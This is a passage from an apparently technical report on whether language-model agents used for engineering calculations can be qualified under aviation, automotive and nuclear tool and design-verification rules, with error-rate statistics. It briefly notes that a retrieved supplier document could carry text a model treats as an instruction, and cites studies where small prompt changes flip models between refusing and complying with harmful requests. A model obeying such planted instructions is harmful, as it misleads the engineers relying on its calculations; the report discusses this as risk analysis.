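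DO-330 allows a company to reuse an earlier qualification if the tool's version, data, requirements and environment are the same and the TQL is no higher. If only the workstation changes, Pothon says, the user can assess the effect without the developer. If the tool itself changes, someone must work out which tests to repeat. A compiler developer can say that a release altered one optimisation step. Retraining a language model can alter every weight, and any behaviour might change as a result, so the cautious choice is to repeat all the tests.

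The agent's input causes a less obvious version problem. This input is all the text the model receives, including earlier messages, solver output and retrieved documents. If the agent retrieves an old calculation for a similar bracket with a safety factor of 1.5, the model may copy that factor into a new calculation that needs 2. A supplier's document could also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

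The company can reduce this risk by starting each task with an empty context, fixing the version of every document in the library, and archiving the full text of each run. It should then treat a new document as a change to the tool, or test the agent on unseen documents.

Analysis of known problems is another item that remains at every level. Pothon says the DO-330 committee wanted users to do this analysis even without the vendor's help, because a tool's limitations might reduce the credit a company can claim. A compiler's error list might show that version 4.2 mishandles a certain kind of loop, so programmers can avoid that loop. If a model vendor warns that its model sometimes misreads tables, engineers can avoid the problem only by not giving it tables. The company's own failure log may be more useful. If most failures involve scanned drawings, for example, the company can exclude scanned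 drawings from the intended use.

### The determinism rule and its history

DO-178B (1992) allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which it defined as those that produce "the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. Kornecki observes that the definition doesn't consider how a tool generates its output, so one can read it as requiring no proof about the tool's internals. On that reading, a neural network could qualify if its output were repeatable.

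The FAA later loosened the rule in Order 8110.49, which the companion study quotes. It said that the usual interpretation was often too restrictive, and that a tool could count as deterministic if "all possible variations of the output from some given input are correct". Its example was a diagram editor that stores its data in tables. The sequence of table entries may vary in ways the user can't control, but an engineer can still establish that the output is correct. Tools that affect the final executable program in the aircraft still had to produce identical output each time.

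The study rejected the looser definition because a mathematical function can't give two outputs for one input. It found that companies didn't know how to demonstrate determinism. One vendor's evidence was the behaviour of more than 6,000 models that people had built with its tool. Most applicants admitted that they didn't usually raise the subject during qualification. The study concluded that the requirement didn't seem realistically testable, and suggested "predictability" as a possible replacement.

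When DO-178C replaced DO-178B, its committee rewrote the section on tools and moved the instructions for qualifying them to DO-330 (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). The new guidance still addresses determinism. In a paper on planning documents, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that the plan for a TQL-5 tool should cover the "means to ensure the determinism of the tool", citing the last paragraph of DO-330's section 2.0.

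The status of the looser interpretation is less certain. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted chapters 5 to 16 of the old order, including the chapter on tools, because other documents now covered their topics or the FAA had removed those topics. A company that wants to rely on the looser interpretation should therefore get the authority's agreement early and shouldn't assume that the old order still counts as policy.

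Even then, it would be of limited help in qualifying a language model. It doesn't matter whether a calculation note ends with "acceptable" or "satisfactory", and two different meshes may both be fine. But the company has to show that every possible variation is correct, and it can't list them all. If the company checks each note as the agent produces it, it is verifying the output, and a tool whose output is fully verified doesn't need qualification.

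### Why a model can vary with sampling switched off

The random choice of tokens is the obvious source of variation, and users can often switch it off so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt sometimes gives different answers.

The reason is that computers store these numbers with limited precision and round each result, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

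Servers process several users' requests in batches to save money. Batch size can affect how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. So the probabilities for one company's request can depend slightly on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but if "160" and "140" are almost tied as the next token, a tiny difference can swap them, and the model then continues from a different number.

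From the user's side, nothing in the environment has changed. Users can hardly include server load in a qualification plan if they can't observe or control it, even though it is arguably part of the environment.

Programmers can fix this by writing the addition routines so that the order stays the same for every batch size. A company that runs its own model can also process one request at a time on a fixed type of chip with fixed software. Sampling becomes repeatable with a fixed seed, the starting value for the random-number generator. These measures tend to slow the model down, and customers of a hosted model generally can't insist on them. For an agent, the search results, file dates and solver output must also be the same on every run.

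A company that does all this has a repeatable tool, but the tool may still be wrong. If the frozen model prints 140 where the standard has 160, it will do so every time. The program that Daniels and Tudor describe, which can't handle 29 February, is also deterministic. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce and investigate a failure, but it applies only to identical input. If the next drawing has "permissible stress" where the last one had "allowable stress", the earlier test doesn't show what the model will print.

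### The four methods in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 gives a car company more choice, listing four methods for qualifying a tool. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), a tool vendor's briefing, describes much the same four as common across safety-critical industries. For TCL3 tools at the two highest ASILs, ISO 26262 favours validating the tool or developing it in accordance with a safety standard.

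To claim **confidence from use**, the company shows that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in a comparable environment, and have recorded its errors systematically. The many conversations people have had with a popular chatbot do not count, because very few were about brackets and hardly anyone recorded the errors. A company could build a useful record by using one frozen model for one task, if engineers checked the output well enough to notice mistakes. The record would lose most of its value when the model changed.

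DO-330 has a section on service history, so TASKING's statement that it directly addresses only tool verification is slightly too strong. Pothon describes how a company might qualify a verification tool at TQL-5, record its performance, and find that some later check never catches anything. The company could then propose dropping that check and raising the tool to TQL-4, using the service history as additional evidence. In principle, this could suit a language model, because the history might make up for some missing development data. However, the lack of findings from the later check would count as evidence only if the check were good enough to find the model's mistakes.

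**Evaluation of the development process.** An assessor examines how the developer specified, built and tested the tool. A model vendor could show careful data handling, release tests and fault tracking, but may not want to. Kornecki found that vendors of conventional tools rarely disclosed their translation algorithms, and considered qualification "most likely doomed" without that access unless the company had built the tool itself. Even full access would not provide enough evidence, because a well-run training process can produce a model with unknown faults.

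In **validation**, the company tests the tool against its specified requirements, examines any failures, and checks how it responds to abnormal conditions. This method is the most promising for a language model because it needs no access to the weights, but it depends heavily on having a definite right answer. Validas gives the example of a program that calculates an AI system's accuracy. The formula uses four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), so a tester can work through the combinations, including those where a count is zero. That program is conventional software. Validating the AI system itself is much harder, since no formula gives the right answer for every drawing.

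**Development to a safety standard.** The developer follows a suitable safety standard when building the tool. This works for the harness, but existing standards assume a process of requirements, design and code, and model weights aren't developed that way. According to Charrier, the draft ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, so this method may become easier to apply.

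### The best case for qualifying a model

A company that wants to try to qualify a language model should choose a small verification task. For example, the model could check whether each software requirement follows the company's ten rules for writing requirements, and output "pass" or the number of the broken rule. Like a static analyser that only checks coding rules, the model would fall under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5, provided the company kept all its other verification.

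It would run a frozen model on its own computer, with fixed-order arithmetic, an empty context for each requirement and no document search. The operational requirements would be the ten rules, with examples. Engineers would label a set of requirements by hand and compare the model's results with their labels. Nobody would need to explain the weights, because TQL-5 doesn't require development data.

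One can reasonably argue that this should be enough. A qualified tool has to provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, which here is review by a tired engineer who has already read hundreds of requirements that week. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. If the model finds more broken rules than the engineers do, rejecting it because it is a neural network seems odd.

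The argument has several weak points, however. Few companies know how many faults their reviewers miss, so most would have to measure this before claiming that the model was better. Engineers may also disagree about the expected results, such as whether a requirement is "unambiguous". The tools that companies managed to qualify in Kornecki's study were usually simple in-house utilities that they could test almost exhaustively, which is impossible for a language model working on free text.

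Narrowing the task can make the language model unnecessary, because the more precisely a company can define a rule, the more likely it is that a short conventional program could check it. Checking that every number has a unit, for example, doesn't need a language model. A model is probably needed to check that a requirement is understandable, but that rule is much harder to specify and test.

Freezing the model also has drawbacks. Newer models will soon outperform it, and each replacement will need a new round of tests. Even the frozen model's output may change on new hardware, because a different chip can round numbers differently.

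Most importantly, the bracket agent can't be qualified at TQL-5, because it can introduce an error. By analogy with criterion 1, it would need TQL-1 for the most critical parts, which requires evidence about functions, design and training that model vendors can't currently supply. ISO 26262's validation method is more flexible in principle, but the company would still need a specification of a correct calculation that is complete enough to test against.

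### What has been approved so far

None of the published cases from 2025 and 2026 qualified a language model. Di Miscio and Saracino argued that NVIDIA's requirements reviewer doesn't need qualification. The China Classification Society approved the concept of one wind-turbine foundation, not the agent that designed it or any later design by that agent.

Someone may have qualified a narrow model without announcing it. Kornecki found no central register of qualified aviation tools, and companies that had qualified tools kept the data private.

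A vendor's qualification may also cover only some of a tool's functions, so buyers should check which ones. DO-330 permits partial coverage, and above TQL-5 it requires a protection mechanism to keep the less strictly qualified functions from affecting the others. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its test program comes with a qualification package and an AI assistant, even if the package covers only the part that runs the tests.

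## How much testing can show about a probabilistic tool

Engineers who can't see how a language model arrives at an answer can still run it many times and count the mistakes. This treats the model as having an error rate, much as a bearing has a failure rate. For the bracket agent, the error rate would be the probability that a calculation note contains a mistake that matters, such as a wrong load or a stress taken from the wrong part of the solver's output.

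### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent gets each calculation wrong with probability p, and the company tests it on n calculations. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% error rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299 calculations without a mistake. If the agent gets all 299 right, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a higher error rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

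For the general case, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, and solve for p. After n trials without an error, the error probability is below

1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

| Error probability to rule out | Error-free trials needed at 95% confidence | One engineer's time to prepare the answers |
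|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | nearly 7 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 67 years |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes four hours for each reference calculation and 1,800 working hours a year.

Engineers already use this arithmetic elsewhere. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of an agent that prepares load data for jet-engine structures, compares it with how aerospace companies qualify materials. The strictest grade, A-basis, is a strength that at least 99% of the material should exceed, at 95% confidence, which corresponds to 299 passes in a row. IEC 61508 has a table of similar figures, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. At 95% confidence, it lists 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. But the table is in an advisory annex, and it applies to existing software that a company wants to put in a safety system,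 not to tools.

A zero-error test will often reject a good tool. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 calculations without a mistake. The company could plan a longer test that allows some errors, since 473 trials with at most one error support the same claim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximate formula for such tests: n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the observed error rate, d is the margin of uncertainty on either side of it, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an observed rate of 0.4% and a margin of half a percentage point, the company needs 615 trials.

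A team has to choose its test plan before it starts testing. If it aims for 299 trials without an error, finds one error and only then decides to continue to 473 trials, its confidence drops to about 92%.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

The bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A company will probably build its test from archived calculations, which over-represent the designs it used to make and the drawings that were easy to read, and which won't include new kinds of parts, such as its first titanium bracket.

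Small variations in a prompt's wording can also change a model's output substantially, as Otten and colleagues warn. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an experiment in which minor changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If one careful person writes all the test prompts, the results may not apply to a department of forty engineers who each phrase requests differently.

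The trials must also be independent. Suppose the company runs the agent ten times on each of 30 drawings and gets 300 correct results. If the agent tends to get a given drawing either always right or always wrong, the company effectively has only 30 trials, which rule out only error rates above 9.5%. If the model is frozen and fully repeatable, the repeat runs add no evidence.

In *DUCTILE*, the agent passed all ten runs of one task. The input files differed from the previous delivery in format, units and node names, and the forces in one direction needed a correction factor of 1.04. Ten passes rule out only error rates above 26%, and only for that task. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend repeating each test case at least ten times before deployment, and there may eventually be hundreds of cases. They consider this enough because an engineer still reviews the output, and they would require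 more repetitions for a more autonomous agent.

Each test also needs a correct answer to compare against. In the same study, one engineer produced the reference answer using the agent, and a company expert then checked it independently. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it wouldn't be a good way to prepare 2,995 answers. A mistake in the answer key that has nothing to do with the agent shows up as a disagreement, which engineers will investigate. But the agent will pass with a wrong answer if the person who wrote the key misread a clause of the design code in the same way.

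Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the company tested, so testing must start again with a new model or prompt. Daniels and Tudor would start again after any software change unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. Keeping it is easy to justify if the company has only changed the format of the agent's log files, but very hard if it has retrained the model.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework from Idaho National Laboratory, suggests that a minor update to an established model may need only a limited set of evaluations. These should catch an obvious deterioration, but 50 error-free tests of the new version, taken alone, rule out only error rates above about 6%.

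Restarting the test can cost less than expected, because a company that has kept its answer key pays mainly for computing time. But if engineers rewrite the prompt to fix errors that the test revealed, they have tuned the agent to those calculations. Passing the same test again then shows little about how the agent will handle new calculations, so the engineers need a new set with its own answer key.

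Fixing errors one by one also improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe the debugging of a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up first, so the remaining ones were rare.

### Errors that get past the check

Most companies would check an agent's calculations before using them, so they also need to know how many errors would remain:

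residual error rate = error rate × share of errors that the check misses

Suppose the agent gets 2% of calculations wrong and the check catches 95% of those errors. The check then misses 5% of 2%, or one calculation in a thousand. A large project might need 500 calculations, and the chance that at least one contains an undetected error is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The 39% depends on errors being independent. If they come in groups, for instance because the agent uses an outdated stress limit for one material, the chance of having any undetected error is lower, but a project that has one probably has several. The average is half an undetected error per project in both cases.

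The formula gives undetected errors as a share of all the agent's calculations. Engineers may care more about their share of the calculations they accept. The two shares are almost equal for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. If the agent is wrong half the time, the same check lets through errors in 2.5% of all calculations, and these make up 4.8% of the accepted ones.

The company also needs evidence that the check catches at least 95% of errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the check has to catch 59 errors out of 59. An agent with a 2% error rate takes about 2,950 calculations to make 59 errors, so measuring the check on real errors is about as much work as showing that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%. Planting errors is much quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

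Engineers also make undetected mistakes, so a residual rate above zero doesn't settle whether the agent is acceptable. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) works out when a checked AI process is at least as good as the process it replaces, assuming that rejected work goes to a fallback as reliable as the old process. Two kinds of error remain in the accepted work: cases that break the written criteria but pass the check, and cases that meet the criteria but not the real requirement. The new process is at least as good if their combined rate doesn't exceed the old process's error rate on the same calculations. So if the check accepts mostly easy brackets, the company should compare the agent with its engineers' record on easy brackets, which is probably very good.

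### The limits of reliability testing

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, far too low for ordinary testing to verify. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

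Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that is seldom used but quick to test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because their subject was real-time software such as flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

A design agent is closer to the exception. A company may need it only a few times a week, and could run hundreds of copies overnight. But those 16 days contain about 14 million tests, and, as Butler and Finelli note, someone must determine whether each answer is correct. For a design agent, the time needed to prepare the correct answers limits testing much more than the time needed to run the tests.

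Littlewood and Strigini concluded that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after seeing it run for a period without failures, should give it an even chance of running for as long again before it fails. Supporting a median of 10⁹ hours to the first failure would therefore take 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

Their formula gives a useful rule of thumb if we count calculations instead of hours. After 299 clean tests, there is about an even chance that the next 299 calculations will all be right. After 2,995 clean tests, the chance that the next 500 will all be right is about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record for the development process raises these figures, but not dramatically.

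Testing works much better for modest reliability targets. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system was allowed to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The target could be this modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

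In the same reply, they call the leap-year example a textbook mistake, since a proper test would sample all the dates on which the program will run. Ladkin (2022) also argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor's examples don't meet the conditions for using the statistical model. Both replies are right about the mathematics. But Daniels and Tudor also say that it is very difficult to identify everything a program depends on in its environment. This is a bigger problem for a language model, because testers know that dates matter to a calendar program but don't know which features of a drawing matter to a language model.

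### No error rate to aim for

The tool classes in DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 determine which evidence a company must produce. The standards set no acceptable error rate for a tool, so even a company with 2,995 clean results would have no figure to compare them with.

The company can't easily derive a rate from the aircraft's 10⁻⁹ either. That figure is a probability per flight hour, whereas a calculation error happens once and then affects every aircraft with that bracket. To relate the two, the company would have to estimate how often an error makes the bracket too weak, whether later tests would reveal it, and how long a weak bracket would last in service.

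Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, suggests why standards leave such numbers out. Engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all, so a standard is unlikely to make it an explicit objective. Ashmore adds that companies that merely follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability.

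Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical test then show whether an AI system complies. They developed the proposal for AI law, where they find that no major framework specifies an acceptable level of risk. Their model is aviation, though its failure rates don't cover software or tools. Their test method makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the system's answer becomes wrong. This could show whether a smudge on a drawing affects the agent, but not how the agent handles a new type of bracket, because that isn't a small change to an old one.

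### Should authorities accept statistical evidence?

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues think people should judge agents by how well they perform on task evaluations, not by "pre-conceived deterministic expectations". They argue that an agent's occasional errors and its ability to cope with unexpected input come from the same source, so a company can't have one without the other. They also expect people to contest the use of agents for certification work.

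Tan would accept statistical evidence on stricter terms. The company must declare a population of recurring tasks, fix the model version, obtain trustworthy answers and watch for changes in the kind of work it receives. Tan rules out this kind of acceptance for tasks that don't recur. Bracket calculations are hard to classify because a company may do hundreds a year and still meet a few unlike any it has done before.

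Those few are the basis of the main objection, which is that errors cluster. They already do in conventional software. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects, and they note that errors are more likely at the limits of a parameter's range. Suppose 98% of the agent's brackets are routine and it gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 2% are unusual and it gets 51% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, as in the earlier example. If the check catches 95% of errors in both groups, the residual rate is 0.05% for routine brackets and about 2.5% for unusual ones. The average of 0.1% is a poor guide for an engineer approving an unusual bracket. The check may also work less well on unusual brackets, since the reviewer has fewer similar designs to compare them with.

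One remedy is to test each group separately and limit the intended use to the groups that pass. This works for routine brackets. To claim an error rate below 1% for unusual brackets, the company would need to test 299 of them, and it may have only a dozen in its archive. It could leave unusual brackets to its engineers, but someone would have to sort the drawings first, and any unusual bracket mistaken for routine would go to the agent.

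## Rules for design calculations and analysis software

If the pump bracket belongs to a nuclear plant, it falls under rules written for designs, not for software. These rules require someone to check safety-related calculations, whether an engineer did them by hand or an agent did them. "Safety-related" covers the parts that keep the reactor's coolant in, shut the reactor down, or limit the release of radiation in an accident.

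The US rules are in *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1970 and sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. Criterion III covers design control, including stress, thermal, hydraulic and accident analyses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last amended the appendix in March 2026 but did not change the requirement to check designs.

### Three ways to check a design

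Criterion III gives three examples of how to verify a design. One is a design review, in which another engineer examines the inputs, assumptions, method and result.

In an **alternate calculation**, someone checks a result by a different or simpler method. Suppose the agent's finite-element run gives a bracket a maximum stress of 142 megapascals, against a limit of 160. An engineer could treat the bracket as a beam fixed at one end, for which the bending stress is 6FL/(bh²). With a load F of 4,000 newtons, a length L of 200 millimetres, a width b of 60 millimetres and a depth h of 24 millimetres, the formula gives 139 megapascals. The two results are close enough to suggest that the agent set up the solver properly and read the right number from its output.

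But an alternate calculation has to start from the drawing to catch a wrong load. If the drawing gives 5,000 newtons and the agent entered 4,000, an engineer who takes the load from the agent's note will still get a matching result, even though the real stress is about 178 megapascals and the bracket is too weak.

The third way is a **test**. A company that relies on a test in place of other checks must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

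Whichever method the company uses, Criterion III requires the checkers to be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they can work for the same organization. It doesn't specify who performed the design when an agent wrote the calculation. The engineer who ran the agent chose the drawing, wrote the instructions and may have supplied the loads. A company might still call the agent the designer and that engineer the checker to save one person's time, but the engineer's part in the design makes this a weak reading.

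NQA-1, the nuclear quality standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), has rules on when a supervisor may verify a subordinate's software design. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reproduces the 2008 wording in a checklist for auditors. The supervisor may verify the design if they didn't set the inputs or dictate a single approach, or if nobody else in the organization is competent to do it. Cursory supervisory reviews don't count as verification. An engineer who gives an agent its loads is in much the same position as a supervisor who has set the inputs, so a second engineer should verify the agent's work.

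### Verify the program or verify each result

Paragraph 401 of NQA-1's Requirement 3 lets a company either verify a design analysis program beforehand or verify the program's results in each application.

Verifying a program beforehand involves two conditions:

- The program must produce correct solutions for its encoded mathematical model, within defined limits for each parameter.
- The encoded model must give a valid solution to the physical problem in that particular application.

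A program that solves the beam formula correctly meets the first condition, but it fails the second if an engineer uses it on a short, thick bracket, because the formula assumes a slender beam. To show that a program gives correct results, the company compares them with hand calculations, results from comparable proven programs, or published data. The company must test the program again after installing it on a different computer or after significant changes to the operating system.

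A conventional solver can meet both conditions, but a language model can't easily meet even the first, because nobody has encoded a mathematical model of the bracket in it. One could reasonably argue that paragraph 401 therefore doesn't apply to the language model, which only prepares the solver's input, as a junior engineer might, and that the company needs to verify only the solver. This wouldn't save much work, because the load, the material and the way the bracket is fixed are all design decisions that somebody still has to check under Criterion III.

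Canada's standard was more explicit about this preparatory work. Its scope, as listed in *N286.7-99, A Canadian Standard Specifying Software Quality Management System Requirements* (Abel, 2000), included programs that transfer data between other programs or do calculations before and after the main analysis. It would have covered a script that wrote the solver's input file. The standard left out the interpretation of results, which came under the rules for design work. It also left out commercial spreadsheet programs but covered the applications that engineers built with them. By analogy, it might have left out a general-purpose language model but would have covered a company's bracket agent built on that model.

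Under NQA-1, the company must also document each analysis. The record includes the purpose, the inputs and their sources, the assumptions (with a note of any that still need verifying), and the name and revision of the program. An agent could draft most of this. AutoSAM's intermediate file lists every extracted value with its source, which is close to what the standard requires for inputs. But the record must also contain or cite evidence that the program has been verified, and the reasons for applying it to the problem. For the language model, the company could supply only its check of that particular result.

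### Dedicating a commercial program

Most engineering software comes from companies without a nuclear quality programme. To rely on this software without checking every result, a nuclear company has to put it through commercial-grade dedication, a procedure for accepting items that weren't developed under nuclear rules. EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2013), a guideline from the US electricity industry's research institute, explains how to do this for design and analysis programs. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.231, which it announced in *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). According to a presentation by NRC branch chief Jackson (*Regulatory Guide 1.231*, 2017), the endorsement covers only safety-related design and analysis programs that aren't installed in plant equipment.

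EPRI compares the choice to drilling holes in a part. A workshop that measures every finished part can use an ordinary commercial drill. If it can't measure them, it has to establish that the drill always makes the right hole, and may need to inspect the drill bits before and after each production run.

The first step is safety classification. The company asks whether a fault in the program could stop a safety-related part from doing its job. The answer depends on what else the company does, as three of EPRI's examples show:

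| Use of the program | What happens to its results | Dedication needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stress analysis for pipe supports in the reactor coolant system | Nobody verifies them independently | Yes |
| Earthquake analysis of components in safety-related piping | Engineers verify every result by another calculation | No |
| Sizing the casing and impeller of a cooling-water pump | Nobody verifies the numbers, but the manufacturer builds and tests a prototype | No |

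The pump example is encouraging for a company that uses an agent. If the company loads a prototype bracket to the worst design conditions, including an earthquake, the bracket should break if the stress calculation was wrong. But the test has to cover every way the bracket could fail, and an afternoon of loading won't reveal a crack that takes twenty years of vibration to grow.

If the program does need dedication, the company analyses how it could fail and chooses critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance that the program will do its safety job. The company sets an acceptance criterion for each characteristic, then verifies it by one or more of four methods:

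1. testing and inspecting the program
2. surveying the supplier's quality controls
3. witnessing key stages of development at the supplier
4. considering the performance record of the supplier and the program.

In EPRI's pipe-stress example, the supplier refuses both a survey and a visit, so the engineer relies on tests. The tests run in the program's real environment, with several scenarios for each type of calculation. The inputs cover the permitted range and go beyond it, and someone works out the correct answers independently in advance. The dedication covers only that application. If the company later wants to analyse the main steam piping with different inputs, it has to dedicate the program again.

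So a supplier's secrecy doesn't rule out dedication, though it would prevent a purchased tool from being qualified at TQL-1. If a language-model vendor kept its training data secret, the nuclear company could still try to dedicate the model by testing it.

However, the definition of a commercial-grade item excludes items that need many inspections during design and manufacture, because a buyer can't verify all their critical characteristics afterwards. EPRI describes how the NRC decided that software could still qualify, since a buyer can confirm through audits, examinations and tests that the developer verified the software properly. A language-model vendor may have plenty of test records, but they probably won't include a check of how the model reads a load from a bracket drawing. It is therefore debatable whether such a model counts as a commercial-grade item.

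### Critical characteristics for a language model

Suppose the company uses the model only to read a bracket drawing and write the solver's input file. The table below adapts EPRI's typical characteristics to that task.

| Characteristic | Possible wording | Can the company measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The weights, harness and settings match the archived copy | Yes for its own copy; a hosted model usually has only a name |
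| Output format | The solver accepts the file, and all forces are in newtons | Yes, on every file |
| Repeatability | The same drawing and instructions give an identical file | Yes, with a frozen model and controlled arithmetic |
| Accuracy | Every load in the file equals the load on the drawing | On a sample, as an error rate |
| Valid inputs | Drawings of steel brackets with one pump and up to six bolts | Partly; nobody can list every layout, footnote and choice of words |
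| Response to bad input | The model writes no file if a load is missing or illegible | Only for the defects that testers think of |
| Completeness | The file contains every load case that matters | Only if an engineer has already listed the load cases |
| Built-in quality | The vendor followed a documented process with reviews and tests | Only if the vendor cooperates |

The first three are the easiest to measure, but accuracy and completeness matter more, because a model can satisfy the first three and still enter 4,000 newtons instead of 5,000.

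EPRI suggests expressing accuracy as a percentage above or below the correct answer. This suits a solver, whose approximations might put a stress 2% too high. A language model that copies a load usually copies it exactly, but when it doesn't, the number could be wrong by any amount. The company would instead have to accept some rate of wrong files, and EPRI's guideline doesn't specify an acceptable rate. The guideline's standard is "reasonable assurance", which EPRI defines as a justifiable level of confidence based on objective and measurable facts.

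A long run of correct files is weaker evidence for a language-model tool than correct test results are for pipe-stress software. A company could argue that engineers don't test pipe-stress software on every possible input either. But stress usually changes smoothly with load, so correct results at 1,000 and 10,000 newtons are good evidence about 5,000. Drawings can't be ordered on a scale like this, so correct results on two drawings don't support the same inference about a third.

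The model also has a problem at selection, before dedication begins. EPRI stresses that dedication doesn't establish whether a program's design suits the job; experts should decide that when they select the program. They check, among other things, whether it has a valid scientific basis, for instance by comparing its results with peer-reviewed papers or an established program. A finite-element program has decades of published theory behind it. Language models have also been studied extensively, but none of that research lets an engineer predict which load a model will read from a cluttered drawing.

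For now, the sensible choice is to verify each output by independent means. EPRI would then classify the model as non-safety-related, perhaps with some extra quality controls, and the company wouldn't have to dedicate it. The company could still use a dedicated solver, but the solver's dedication would not cover the input file, beyond requiring its values to stay within the limits the company tested.

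These rules may soon change. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing, separate from its review of how its rules fit AI. Plant owners could choose a new quality assurance framework aligned with international practice. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes a new appendix with streamlined criteria as an alternative to Appendix B. Owners could also change some analysis methods without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. In August, the society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final rule. Appendix B would remain available, so a company that has built its procedures around Criterion III could keep them.

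### Aircraft systems and structures

Aviation has guidance on engineering models for aircraft systems and a separate rule for structural strength. The guidance is in SAE's *Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development* (AIR6276), published in March 2026. It is an information report, so it suggests an approach but sets no requirements. Its definition of a tool includes products that automate complex development tasks, which seems broad enough to cover an agent.

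SAE suggests that a team start with the decision that a model or tool will inform. The team first works out how much the model or tool contributes to that decision, then what an error would do, and then which steps in the process could catch the error or increase confidence in the tool. One of SAE's examples is a model for analysing the control gains of a roll control system, which determine how strongly the system responds. The other is a program that checks the connections of an avionics network for problems.

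This fits an agent better than the three criteria in DO-178C because it applies whether or not the output is software. An agent has little influence on the final decision if it suggests ten network layouts and engineers analyse each one with an established program, but a great deal if it reports that the chosen layout has no faults and nobody checks. However, SAE's report concerns the development of aircraft systems, and a bracket's strength is a structural question.

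Under 14 CFR 25.307, the FAA's rule on proof of structure for large airplanes, an applicant may use structural analysis only if the structure conforms to one "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise the applicant must do tests, at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves. The condition applies to the method and the structure together. For example, finite-element analysis has a long record on machined aluminium brackets but may have no useful record on a 3D-printed lattice.

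The rule doesn't mention software tools, and it leaves open what "method" means when an agent does the work. An applicant could say that the method is still finite-element analysis, so past experience with it counts. An FAA engineer might reply that this experience comes from analysts who knew how to choose loads, supports and mesh, and that the agent now makes those choices. The engineer's view seems stronger, since two analysts can get quite different stresses from the same program. An applicant could address the objection by having an experienced analyst approve the agent's choices before the solver runs.

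### What makes a simulation credible

Engineers who run simulations have their own standards for how far to trust the results. ASME's V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, V&V 20 covers fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 covers medical devices. All three rely on the same kinds of evidence, which roughly match the two conditions in paragraph 401.

**Code verification** tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Developers run the program on problems with known exact answers and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts as the mesh gets finer.

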